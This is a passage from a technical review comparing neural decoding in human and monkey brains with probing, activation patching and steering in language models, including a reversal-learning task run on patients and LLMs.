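Their second analysis is more convincing. They measured how well a decoder could distinguish each pair of colours, then tested whether colours for different rules were easier to tell apart than colours for the same rule. Because the colours assigned to each rule varied between participants, colour alone shouldn't produce this pattern on average. They compared the scans with recordings of other people doing the same task during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks the brain's magnetic fields millisecond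 by millisecond.

The rule pattern shared by the two kinds of recording peaked 285 to 385 milliseconds before the response in the multiple-demand network, and 130 milliseconds before it in early visual cortex. A decoder that detected only colour should have succeeded in visual cortex first, soon after the square changed colour. The later peak in visual cortex suggests that the network sends information about the rule back there. But these times come from group averages and have no margins of error.

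### The same rules for sights and sounds

*Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* (Jackson, Rich and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the brain represents a rule in the same way for sights and sounds. On each trial, each of the 32 participants either saw four lines and looked for the shortest, or heard four tones and listened for the highest. The rule determined which button went with each place in the sequence. If the target came second, for example, the correct button was the first under one rule and the third under the other. Each rule had two symbols as cues on visual trials and two spoken words, such as "dogs" and "post", on auditory trials.

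The table shows how accurately decoders identified the rule from activity in the multiple-demand network.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Visual trials | Visual trials | 58.4% |
| Auditory trials | Auditory trials | 57.4% |
| Visual trials | Auditory trials | 48.4% |
| Auditory trials | Visual trials | 51.1% |

The evidence for decoding within hearing was only just substantial, with a Bayes factor of 3.1. For both tests between the senses, the Bayes factors favoured chance performance. AUROC, which isn't affected by an overall shift in activity between the senses, was 0.55 and 0.52, though the 0.55 result was inconclusive. The method can detect a code that the senses share, since in motor cortex a decoder trained to distinguish inner from outer button presses in one sense also worked in the other.

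Jackson and colleagues conclude that the network represents the rules differently for each sense. Some of the same voxels seem to be involved for both senses, because 33.4% of the most informative voxels for one sense were also among the most informative for the other, compared with 26.9% expected by chance.

Difficulty is an unlikely explanation for these results. Someone who finds rule one harder with lines will probably find it harder with tones too, so a decoder that detected difficulty should have worked across the senses. The cues are harder to rule out because the symbols and spoken words have little in common, so a decoder that detected traces of the cues would work within each sense but not across them.

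To check this, Jackson and colleagues trained a decoder on one set of cues and tested it on the other, but the results were not robust. They say the test may have lacked statistical power because it had only half as many training trials. They still doubt that the cues explain everything, because they analyzed only the period after all four lines or tones, a couple of seconds after the cue. But people could still have been keeping the cue in mind then.

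### The same controls in language models

With a language model, the researcher can use many more cues, because she can rewrite the prompt hundreds of times without tiring anyone.

In the noun experiment, the researcher could reword the animal question as "Is it a living creature?" and the size question as "Would it be too large for a small carton?" The researcher then trains a rule probe on the original wordings and tests it on the new ones. If accuracy drops from 100% to around 50% while the model still answers correctly, the probe was detecting the original words. The probe could succeed on a single new wording per rule by luck, so it is safer to write several and leave each out of training in turn.

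A probe could still pass this test by detecting the topic of the question, since "animal" and "creature" have related meanings. Arbitrary cues remove that possibility. Each prompt can begin by defining both cues, as in "Red: is it an animal? Blue: is it bigger than a shoebox?", and then give one colour and one noun. The researcher swaps the definitions in half of the prompts. The table shows the expected accuracy of a probe trained only on the original definitions.

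| The probe detects | Original definitions | Swapped definitions |
|---|---|---|
| The active rule | 100% | 100% |
| The colour word | 100% | 0% |
| Only the topics mentioned | 50% | 50% |

The order of the definitions should vary independently of everything else. Otherwise the probe could learn that the active rule is whichever one the prompt defines first.

"Is it an animal?" is shorter than "Is it bigger than a shoebox?", so the noun comes earlier in the prompt. A probe could identify the rule by reading the noun's position from the model's states. To prevent this, the researcher can match the number of tokens in the two questions, or write long and short wordings of both. To test for it, she can add a few neutral words before the animal question. If the probe then labels more of these trials as "size rule", it is responding to length.

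**Difficulty and confidence.** The answer margin is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the incorrect one. Two rules can both give 100% accuracy with very different margins, so matching accuracy isn't enough. The researcher can choose words with similar margins under both rules, or regress out the margin using coefficients estimated from the training words alone. She can also check whether, among animal-rule trials, the probe tends to label those with low margins as "size rule". If it does, it is detecting confidence. Todd and colleagues' argument applies here to experiments with several models. If half of the models are more confident under one rule and half under the other, the average margins can be equal, but a probe fitted to each model can still succeed.

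**Label words.** If a probe for the active answer was trained in one answer format and its predictions reverse in the other, it was detecting the letter. If it works in both formats but its accuracy drops to 50% with new labels, such as 1 and 2, it depends on the particular labels. A rule probe is suspect if it labels trials with the answer A as one rule and trials with the answer B as the other.

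**Meaningless cues.** The researcher can put an invented word, such as "florp" or "dax", before the animal question and train a probe to identify the word. The probe will probably score near 100% even though the rule never changes, so a high score on familiar wordings is little evidence that a probe has found the rule. To get a baseline for new wordings, she can split a set of invented words into two groups at random, then train a probe to tell the groups apart using some words from each and test it on the rest. Over many random splits, accuracy should average about 50%, though it will be much higher for some splits by chance. If accuracy on new real wordings is no higher than on the luckier splits, there is no good evidence that the probe has found anything common to each rule's wordings.

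### Does decoding show what a system represents?

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, object to an assumption behind much of this work, which they call the "decoder's dictum". It holds that if a decoder can read information from brain activity, this is good evidence that the activity represents that information. Defenders of the dictum argue that brain cells can combine their inputs in roughly the way a linear decoder does, so the brain can use whatever the decoder can read. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear decoder will use any difference between conditions, including those the brain never uses.

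Decoding accuracy can mislead. An fMRI study decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5, although V5 is specialised for motion. Failure to decode can mislead too. Recordings from single cells in monkeys show that some areas strongly represent face identity, yet fMRI decoders could not read identity from the same areas. This is also a reason to be cautious about the failure to decode rules between sight and hearing.

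The evidence is stronger if the decoded information is related to behaviour. In another study they describe, decoders could read the category of a shape from two visual regions, but from one of them only when people answered correctly. This suggests that information in that region might guide the answer. A comparable test for rule switching would check whether the rule probe indicates the old rule on trials where the system mistakenly applies it. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which the multiple-demand network carried incorrect information when people gave incorrect responses.

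Ritchie and colleagues don't think predicting behaviour is enough, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. They want a psychologically plausible account of how the arrangement of internal states produces the behaviour. For example, some studies have found that people respond faster when their brain activity is further from a decoder's boundary, as a standard theory of perceptual decisions predicts.

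The controls for wording, length, confidence and labels help identify what a decoder has detected, but they exclude only the explanations the researcher thought to test. A language model could still encode the active rule in a form that passes every control and never use that encoding, as may happen with exclusive-or combinations. Testing whether the model uses the encoding requires changing its internal state.

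## Changing the internal rule while the item stays the same

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in one of its internal states. The researcher copies the state from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes. In a rule-switching experiment, the model applies the size rule in one run and the animal rule in the other.

### Copying a state from one rule to the other

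Suppose a model correctly answers "no" for "mouse" under the size rule and "yes" under the animal rule. The experiment then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the size-rule prompt (the source) and save its state at one layer and one position, such as the last token.
2. Run the model on the animal-rule prompt (the destination) and note its answer.
3. Run the destination prompt again, but overwrite the state at that layer and position with the saved one. The later layers carry on from there.

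In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) write M(x | h ← h(x′)) for the output of model M on the destination prompt x when the researcher replaces the state h with its value from the source prompt x′.

The answer may move towards "no" without reaching it, so researchers usually work with the margin m, here the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The share of the change that the patch produces is

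(m_patched − m_destination) / (m_source − m_destination).

If the margin is 3 in the destination run, −2 in the source run and 0.5 after the patch, the share is (−2.5) / (−5) = 0.5. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) calls a measure of this kind a restoration score. The paper used sentences that a model had to complete with a noun it had already seen, and found that patches worked best at the noun in early layers and at the final token in late layers. A patch at the final token of the last layer isn't informative, because the model has nothing left to compute and the patch always copies the source's answer.

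### Has the rule moved, or only the answer?

If the answer for "mouse" changes from "yes" to "no", the patch may have carried over the size rule or just the answer "no". Using a different word in the destination prompt distinguishes the two. The researcher can take the state from "mouse" under the size rule (no) and insert it into "wardrobe" under the animal rule (also no). The output changes to "yes" if the patch carried over the size rule and the model applies it to "wardrobe", but stays "no" if the patch carried over only the answer.

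The state might carry the word "mouse" without the size rule, in which case the model would apply the animal rule to "mouse" and also answer "yes". Taking the source state from "spoon" excludes this possibility, because the answer for "spoon" is "no" under both rules.

| Source (size rule) | Destination (animal rule) | Nothing moves | Answer moves | Word moves | Rule moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
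| mouse | mouse | yes | no | yes | no |
| mouse | wardrobe | no | no | yes | yes |
| spoon | wardrobe | no | no | no | yes |
| horse | mouse | yes | yes | yes | no |

In the last two rows, the answer changes only if the patch moves the rule. The source word is congruent, the destination word is incongruent, and both have the same answer before the patch. The two rows also predict changes in opposite directions, so a patch that simply makes "yes" more likely would not produce both. As a control, the researcher can insert the state for "spoon" under the animal rule into "wardrobe" under the animal rule. If that also produces a "yes", the patch is disrupting the model rather than changing its rule.

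Li and Webb's role swaps in small networks were a test of this kind because the researchers counted only the answers that the other pattern required for the new prompt.

Variengien and Winsor changed the internal rule in pretrained models, using a question as the rule and a story as the item. They took the middle-layer state at the last token of a prompt asking for the city in one story, and inserted it into a prompt with a different story and a different question. The model named the city in the second story. If the patch had carried over the answer, the model would have named the first story's city. If it had carried over the story, the model would have answered the second question. Because the task has many possible answers, each explanation predicts a different one, so a single patch is enough to tell them apart.

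The experiments tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including translation and code. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the correct answer kept more than 70% of its normal probability after the patch. At the last token, middle layers apparently process the question and later layers look up the answer.

### Rules spread over several examples

When examples teach the rule, there may be no single state to copy. Earlier work found that copying the state at the final position of a prompt with examples into a prompt without them could make a model do the task. Researchers called this state a task vector. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, confirmed this in LLaMA-7B for naming capitals, where one example is enough to identify the task. They then tested rules that need several examples, such as labelling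 a string 1 if it has more than five characters and 0 otherwise.

For these rules, they also patched the states at the answer position of every example. The destination prompt had the same number of examples but with random answers, so it contained no information about the rule. The table compares accuracy after each patch with accuracy on the original prompts. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Rule for answering 1 | Original prompt | Task vector, averaged over prompts | States at all answer positions |
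|---|---|---|---|
| More than five characters (a and b only) | 78% | 61% | 66% |
| More than five characters (any letters) | 72% | 56% | 63% |
| Digit is 5 or more | 64% | 62% | 60% |
| y is at least x, 8 examples | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| y is at least x, 16 examples | 71% | 56% | 61% |

Zheng and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that task vectors don't exist for rules like these. The task vector did worse in four of the five rows and slightly better in the third, and in the first row it still recovered 11 of the 28 points above guessing. For capitals, the best layers for patching were earlier at the answer positions than at the final position, as if the model first stored something at each example and then gathered it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples, which is compatible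 with this result.

A failed patch at the last token is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't represent the rule.

### Working out the answer and naming it

The state might contain a copied answer either as the word the model is about to produce or as a more general "yes" that later layers still have to put into words. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, separated the two forms by changing the label words.

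In the main task, a model judged whether one sentence follows from another. The examples in the source prompt used the labels "true" and "false", and those in the destination prompt used other pairs, such as "cat" for true and "dog" for false. The two prompts ended with different sentence pairs, chosen so that the source answer was, for example, "true" and the destination answer "dog". The researchers then copied the state at the last token from the source prompt into the destination prompt, one layer at a time. The model should answer "true" if the copied state carries the word, and "cat" if it carries the judgement without the word.

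Gemma-7B gave all three answers, depending on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Most common result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 17 | dog | the judgement isn't ready yet |
| 18 to 20 | cat, in at least 70% of cases for nearly all label pairs | the judgement moves without its word |
| 21 to 27 | increasingly true | the word moves |

Three other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, showed the same order. With four news topics, patched models sometimes produced words that were in neither prompt's list of labels, such as "politics" for stories labelled "world".

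Tao and colleagues recognised that the copied state might carry only the sentence pair, leaving the destination run to compute the answer. This is the moved-word problem from the table for "mouse" and "wardrobe". In a second experiment, they gave the source prompt a different task, such as detecting negation, but kept the same examples and the labels "true" and "false". The destination prompt always asked whether one sentence followed from the other, so only the source run could compute the answer to the new task. In all but one setting, the destination run still gave that answer well above the 50% expected by chance, starting at about the same layers. But the success rates varied a lot between tasks, and Tao and colleagues treat this experiment as weaker evidence than the first.

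Patching the last token in the middle layers can therefore move a judgement, but a judgement is an answer and shouldn't count as a rule. The same method works for the nouns. If the source prompt uses A for "yes" and the destination prompt uses B for "yes", copying the letter and copying the "yes" lead to different responses.

### Following a rule through the network

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters apply a rule that pairs sentences with arbitrary labels. Each prompt lists up to 12 short sentences with their labels, for example "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and ends with a new sentence to label. The margin here compares the correct label with the other one, and a margin of 2 means the correct label is about seven times as probable.

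An attention head compares a vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier position, then copies in "value" vectors from the positions that match best. In Gao and Gao's proposed explanation, each label in the prompt works like an entry in a lookup table. The key records the class of the preceding sentence, and the value records the label itself. When the model reaches the new sentence, heads in the upper layers find the entries whose class matches and copy out their labels.

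To test this, they made pairs of prompts that differed in only one respect and copied keys or values at the label positions from one prompt to the other. The table shows the change in margin in Qwen3-4B when they patched only the eight heads that distinguished the classes most sharply. The two rows use different sets of prompts.

| Change to the examples | Effect of the whole change | Copying keys only | Copying values only |
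|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange "foo" and "bar" throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

Exchanging the labels, which fully reverses the rule, affects the output mainly through the attention values, while changing a sentence affects it mainly through the keys. Across all heads in layers 21 to 29, patching the values transferred 86% of the effect of exchanging the labels, and patching the keys transferred 82% of the effect of changing a sentence. When the replacement sentence belonged to the same class as the original, no patch moved the margin by more than 0.06.

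These patches can't have copied the answer for the new sentence, because the labels come before that sentence in the prompt. An experimenter who puts the rule before the item can also prevent this copying by patching only positions before the item.

When Gao and Gao copied the keys and values at the label positions in every layer, they exactly reproduced the effect of exchanging the labels. They point out that this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one. The two prompts differ only at those positions, so replacing everything that other positions can receive from them amounts to changing the prompt. Only patches restricted to some layers, or to keys or values alone, can provide evidence about what the model has learned.

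### When the label already means something

Gao and Gao also replaced the arbitrary labels with meaningful ones. In one version, they labeled sentences about animals "animal" and sentences about food "food". In the other, they swapped the labels, as in the flipped-label experiments.

Let R be the part of the margin that follows the examples and P the part that follows the meanings of the words. Both parts favour the correct answer when the labels are ordinary, so the margin is R + P. They conflict when the labels are exchanged, so the margin is R − P. R is therefore half the sum of the two margins, and P is half the difference. The table shows the results for four sizes of Qwen3.

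| Parameters | Ordinary labels | Exchanged labels | R (examples) | P (word meaning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The margin on exchanged labels is near zero here because two strong influences nearly cancel, although the result looks like guessing. The same cancellation may explain why Krishna Kumar's Llama model gave the flipped label for about half of the film reviews. Larger models follow exchanged labels better because R grows faster than P.

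The lookup heads account for R. Gao and Gao first found a set of these heads using arbitrary labels, then had to add 110 more to cover meaningful labels, for a total of 189 in the 4-billion-parameter model. When they kept only those 189 heads active at the final position, R fell by 0.16, compared with 2.89 when they kept a random set of the same size.

They place P outside this circuit. Part of their evidence is that removing most of the network's feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, lowered the margin by 3.8 with ordinary labels and 1.1 with arbitrary ones. But the margin was about three times as large with ordinary labels to begin with, so the proportional loss was similar. More usefully, P rose by about 2 in all three models when they removed the late heads outside the circuit. Those heads seem to suppress the usual answer, so it must come from somewhere else.

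The study covers short sentences, two classes and at most 12 examples, and some of its predictions failed. For instance, a formula for how much the heads attend to matching labels didn't hold for prompts with 18 examples.

### A repair that only pushed one label

Researchers can also change a model's state by steering, which means adding the same vector to it for every input. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) shows that a successful result can easily be misleading.

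Yuan and Vlachos gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a statement and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed ("entailment") or was impossible ("contradiction"). The model did almost perfectly on entailments, such as concluding "Bob is a friend of Alice" from "Alice is a friend of Bob". It correctly labelled none of 4,957 contradictions, such as "Alice is married to Bob" followed by "Alice is married to Alice". Yuan and Vlachos then built a steering vector from the difference between the model's average states on successes and on failures. When they added the vector only on the kinds of problem the model had been failing, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%.

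Their check, Cross-Rule Transfer, applies the same vector to logical rules that the model already handles at least 95% of the time. A real repair should not lower accuracy on those rules, but accuracy on 500 entailment problems fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The model wrongly answered "contradiction" on 298 of them because the vector pushed it toward that answer regardless of the problem.

Two further tests support this. On three other reasoning tasks, directly raising the score of the word "contradiction" gave the same accuracy as steering. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, steering only the final label produced the full "repair", while steering only the reasoning produced none.

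The paper seems inconsistent in two places. Its formula for the vector, read literally, should push towards "entailment". The text also states that no strength of steering fixed contradictions without damaging entailments, but a table lists 100% accuracy at three weaker strengths. The collapse at the chosen strength is clear enough, but the evidence comes mainly from one small model. A second model, Qwen-3.5-9B, didn't qualify for the test because it got only 45.2% of the entailment problems right before steering.

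Qwen's vector pushed towards "entailment", and accuracy on the entailment problems rose to 74.2%. But any vector that always pushes towards "entailment" will pass a test made up entirely of entailments. The test therefore has to include items with different correct answers. In the noun experiment, a patch that only adds "yes" would correctly change "wardrobe" when the rule switches to size, but it would wrongly leave "mouse" at "yes" and could wrongly change "spoon" to "yes".

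It also helps to decide in advance where an intervention should have no effect. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) counted a patch as successful only if it moved the log-probability gap by more than 1 when a constraint applied and by no more than 1 with the constraint removed.

### States the model would never produce

Even a patch that passes these tests can put the model into a state that no ordinary prompt would cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case in which all natural states lie within a circle. If the radius is 1, the states (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both inside the circle. Copying the second number of (0, 0.9) into (0.9, 0) gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle, 1.27 from the centre. Copying a whole state avoids this problem but can still create an unnatural combination,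 such as a state computed for "spoon" in a prompt about "wardrobe".

An unnatural state can produce the expected answer by a route that the model never normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such routes into four language models. The routes stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts but could switch on during an intervention. Measuring how far the altered state was from natural ones didn't identify the interventions that had succeeded this way. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", this measure's AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46. Interventions optimised to change the answer were especially likely to use the hidden routes, which accounted for 81% to 100% of those interventions' successes on that task.

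How often this happens in unmodified models is less certain. Liu and Chen developed a better check, which forces later parts of the network back into their normal range and measures how much of the effect disappears. It flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. On a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of the successful interventions that were barred from using the main natural signal. These figures could be too low, because the check often misses routes in which each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

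### Other places that carry the same information

A successful patch shows that changing one place is enough to change the answer, but the model may hold the same information elsewhere too. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues that factual recall in language models is redundant in this way.

Gao and Gao's lookup heads show that searching for a single location could be misleading. Removing any one of them lowered the margin in Qwen3-4B by at most 0.09. Removing 20 together lowered it by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads did almost nothing. Copying the output of those 20 lookup heads from a prompt with the opposite answer carried 60% of the change, leaving 40% for other routes. With 17 of the 20 disabled, multiplying the output of the remaining three by four recovered less than half of the loss on one set of labels and about a tenth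 on another.

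## Worked case: unannounced reversals in people and language models

In a reversal task, every correct answer changes at once without warning, and the subject finds out only by getting one wrong. Researchers have given versions of one such task to monkeys, people with electrodes in their brains, and language models, and analysed the internal states of all three with the same measures.

Four items each have a correct response, left or right. Two rules, which these studies call contexts, assign the responses, and the second context reverses all four. In the versions for people and language models, the context changes every 15 to 32 trials. A correct response earns a large or small reward, and a wrong one earns nothing. With four invented words, the answers could be:

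| Word | Correct in context 1 | Correct in context 2 | After one error on "baf", with the rule | After one error on "baf", with only word–answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baf | left | right | right | right |
| teq | left | right | right | left |
| zir | right | left | left | right |
| dru | right | left | left | right |

Suppose context 2 begins just before "baf" appears. The subject answers "left", which is now wrong. A subject who knows the rule then reverses the other three answers as well. If the subject has learned only which answer goes with each word, they have to relearn all four answers, and make four errors instead of one. The two kinds of subject differ on the first appearance of each of the other three words after the initial error. Researchers call these appearances inference trials.

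A subject can do fairly well on these trials without reversing anything. Once "right" turns out to be correct for "baf", the answer is "left" for "zir" and "dru" and "right" for "teq". A subject who presses the opposite key from the one that was just correct will get the next new word right two times in three. Scoring "teq" separately from "zir" and "dru" would expose this habit, because it always fails on "teq".

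After a few changes, the subject has also seen both contexts before and could recall the earlier answers instead of reversing the current ones. To tell which is happening, an experimenter could introduce a fifth word in context 1 and test it in context 2, where it has never appeared. Only a subject that has learned that the contexts are opposites could answer correctly.

### Recordings from the human hippocampus

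Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, recorded individual brain cells in people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. Courellis's doctoral dissertation, *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (2025), gives the details in a chapter based on the preprint. Seventeen patients learned by trial and error whether to press left or right for four pictures (a person, a macaque, a fruit and a car).

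The patients completed 42 sessions, with new pictures each time. The researchers dropped six sessions in which patients did no better than chance on ordinary trials. They classed each of the other 36 as "inference present" if the patient scored significantly above 50% on the first inference trial after each change, and as "inference absent" otherwise.

This is a strict test, because a session had at most 15 changes, and with 15 a patient needed at least 12 correct answers (80%) to pass. A patient with 11 correct answers would have been in the "absent" group, so that label means only that the evidence for inference was too weak.

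The analysis covered 2,694 cells in six brain areas, including 494 in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. No single patient provided enough cells, so the researchers pooled cells across patients and treated them as coming from one brain. The four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. The researchers tested all 35 groupings to compare meaningful ones with arbitrary ones. They used ordinary decoding, CCGP (a decoder's accuracy on conditions left out of its training) and the parallelism score (how well the change between contexts lines up across pictures).

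In the inference-present sessions, the hippocampus represented in abstract form both the context and which pictures shared an answer, meaning that a decoder for either variable also worked on the left-out conditions. Pictures that share an answer still do so when the answers reverse (like "baf" and "teq" in the table). Neither variable was abstract in the hippocampus in the other sessions, and no other brain area represented both abstractly.

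Decoders identified the picture about equally well in sessions without and with inference (73% and 76%). Within a pair of pictures, they also identified the context about equally well (63% and 67%, not a significant difference). But a context decoder trained on some pictures worked on others only in the sessions with inference. The hippocampus therefore carried some information about the context even when patients failed to infer the change. In the sessions without inference, the context changed the activity differently for each picture, so a decoder trained on the person and the macaque did not work on the fruit and the car.

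The same difference appears in individual cells. For cells that responded to particular pictures, Courellis scored how consistently the change of context moved their firing in the same direction across pictures, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average score was 1.8 in sessions without inference and 2.9 in sessions with it. Stronger activity can't explain the clearer context signal, because hippocampal cells fired less in the inference-present sessions (1.4 times a second on average, compared with 3.4). A few sessions with unusually active cells accounted for much of that gap, but firing was still about a third lower when those sessions were excluded.

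In inference-present sessions, decoders could also identify the context on correct trials but not before errors, even in the second before the picture appeared. This comparison excluded the unavoidable error after each change. It is stronger evidence than the comparison between sessions, which partly compares different patients.

### Learning the structure from instructions

After the first session, the experimenter told every patient that the pictures' correct answers usually changed together. The second session began after a break of about four minutes and used new pictures. Five patients made the inference only in the second session, four never made it, and three had made it from the start. The remaining five patients did not perform well enough on ordinary trials in both sessions to be compared.

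In the five patients who improved, the abstract context signal appeared in the hippocampus along with the new behaviour. It didn't appear in the four who never made the inference, although they had heard the same instructions and practised as much. The five who improved had already practised for a whole session and still had to learn the answers for the new pictures by trial and error, so the Zuckerman Institute's *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought* overstates the result when it describes the improvement as learning from verbal instruction alone. A group that completed two sessions without the instructions would show how much of the change came from practice.

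### The earlier work with monkeys

Bernardi and colleagues had developed CCGP and the parallelism score for recordings from two monkeys doing a similar reversal task. In the monkeys, the context was represented abstractly in the hippocampus and two frontal areas before the stimulus appeared. In the human patients, the signal was strong only in the hippocampus. Courellis suggests that training explains the difference, since the monkeys had practised extensively before the recordings and the patients had never seen the task. An abstract from the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) reports similar arrangements in a simulated multilayer network, so they are not specific to brains.

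People and monkeys also differed in what carried over from one context to the other. In the human hippocampus, it was the pairing of the pictures, and in the monkeys, it was the chosen response. Both can't carry over at once, because they give opposite predictions after a full reversal, as role and correct answer do in Li and Webb's networks. The type of picture may partly explain the difference, because the patients saw recognisable objects and the monkeys saw abstract patterns.

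These recordings can't show that the brain needs an abstract context signal to make the inference. *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* comes closer to testing a cause. It found that hippocampal activity in macaques continually tracked the probability of a reversal, and that briefly disrupting each of three connected brain regions with ultrasound impaired performance on reversal tasks. This shows that performance depends on the circuit, but not whether it depends on how the circuit's activity is arranged.

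### The same task as text

In a preprint from June 2026, Zeng and Wang turned the task into text and ran 30 sessions with each of 11 openly available base models, which had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote each past trial as a line such as "baf left $25". The prompt contained all the lines so far, followed by the next word, and the model's answer was whichever of "left" and "right" it scored higher.

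They also tested four commercial models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and people recruited online. They sorted sessions with the same test that Courellis and colleagues used. People made the inference in the largest share of sessions, followed by the commercial models and then the open ones. Among the open models, the share rose with size (a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of the number of parameters).

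The comparison with people is uneven, however. The researchers excluded 17 of 58 people for scoring below 80% overall, whereas a model only had to beat chance on the last trial before each change. Someone who relearns every word separately makes at least four errors per block, and blocks averaged about 23 trials, so even with a perfect memory that person could score only about 83%. The cut-off therefore removed many of the people who would have counted as "inference absent".

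Zeng and Wang also emphasise that people and models recovered in the same way in the inference-present sessions. Both fell to nearly 0% correct on the first trial after a change, then rose to over 90% (people) and about 80% (models) on the second. But the researchers had selected these sessions for high scores on that second trial, and a session needed about 80% to qualify. The matching curves are therefore weak evidence that people and models solve the task in the same way.

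### What the models' states contained

The researchers recorded the state just before the model answered, left out the first and last layers, and joined the states from the other layers into one long vector. Averaged over sessions and over the six possible pairs of words, the results were:

| Measure | Word, without inference | Word, with inference | Context, without inference | Context, with inference |
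|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| CCGP | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Parallelism score | 0.966 | 0.954 | 0.407 | 0.495 |

Probes identified the word almost perfectly in both kinds of session, as expected, since the word was the last thing in the prompt. Information about the context was present at the same time, and only this context signal differed between successful and unsuccessful sessions. As in the hippocampus, the signal was more uniform across items when the model inferred the change.

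The models' results are less clear-cut than the patients'. CCGP for the context rose by 0.096, but ordinary probe accuracy also rose by 0.074, so most of the gain could come from a stronger context signal rather than a more uniform one. The parallelism score is better evidence of uniformity, but at 0.495 it is far below the 1 that a perfectly uniform change would give.

The difference might also come from the models themselves. Larger models tended to have clearer context signals and made the inference more often, so they account for a larger share of the sessions with inference. The researchers' significance test shuffled sessions without keeping each model's sessions together. Comparing sessions with and without inference within the same model would remove this problem. Within the sessions with inference, the context signal was also weaker on error trials, but errors are most common just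 after a change, when the prompt contains the least evidence of the new context.

### The context is already in the prompt

After each trial, the researchers added the correct response to the prompt, even if the model had given the other one. After a mistake, the model received only a labelled example, such as "baf right $25", that contradicted earlier lines, with no statement that it had been wrong. This keeps the model's mistakes from changing the text, but the last few lines usually show which context is in force. A model could also find an earlier stretch of the prompt where "baf" went with "right" and copy the other answers from there.

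As a result, probes could decode the context from the language model before the next word appeared, with an accuracy of 0.895 in sessions without inference and 0.921 in sessions with it. In the hippocampus, the context could not be decoded at that stage in sessions without inference. A high context score is therefore poor evidence by itself that a language model is making the inference, and only the difference between the two kinds of session is informative.

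Most of the recorded trials didn't require inference, because only three in each block are inference trials and on the rest the model can repeat the answer the word had last time. The measurements therefore describe sessions in which inference occurred, rather than the model's state when it infers the change. To study that state, researchers could train the probe on the later trials of each block and test it only on the inference trials. They should also hold out whole blocks, because neighbouring trials share most of their text and a probe might recognise the block instead of the context.

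### Lower and higher layers

Zeng and Wang divided each model's layers into thirds. Probes identified the word with about 99% accuracy in all three, but the context signal varied with depth. The table shows probe accuracy for the context when the analysis included all eight combinations of word and context.

| Layers | Without inference | With inference |
|---|---|---|
| Lower third | 0.346 | 0.449 |
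| Middle third | 0.708 | 0.711 |
| Higher third | 0.701 | 0.881 |

The difference is clear in the higher layers, where CCGP also rose by 0.155 and the parallelism score by 0.064. The lower layers score below the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably because their states encode little besides the word. A chance association between a word and a context in the training data then means the opposite association in the test data, similar to the bias Snoek and colleagues found in brain decoding.

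CCGP can fall below 0.5 for a related reason. In the version with eight combinations, the researchers left out one combination from each context. If one of them is "baf" in context 1, the training data may include "baf" in context 2, in which case a probe that relies on the word will be wrong. The version for pairs leaves out the tested words in both contexts, so the probe can't make this mistake. This probably explains why CCGP for context in sessions with inference was 0.666 in the first version and 0.850 in the second.

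### Two ways of training the models

Zeng and Wang then trained the same base models in two ways, which avoids comparing large models with small ones. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the models to predict the responses and rewards in other sessions of the task that used different invented words. In the other, they rewarded only a particular arrangement of internal states and did not train the models to predict any text.

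For the second method, called GeoStruct, let μ(k, r, o) be the average state in context k when the correct response is r and the reward is o. For each combination of response and reward, the change between contexts is

d(r, o) = μ(2, r, o) − μ(1, r, o).

This gives four difference vectors. Training increased the cosine similarity between them, making them more parallel, and did the same for the differences between left and right and between the two rewards.

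| Models | Sessions with inference | Accuracy on the first inference trial |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 16.2% | 45% |
| Trained on task sequences | 76.1% | 77% |
| Trained with GeoStruct | 43.2% | 63% |

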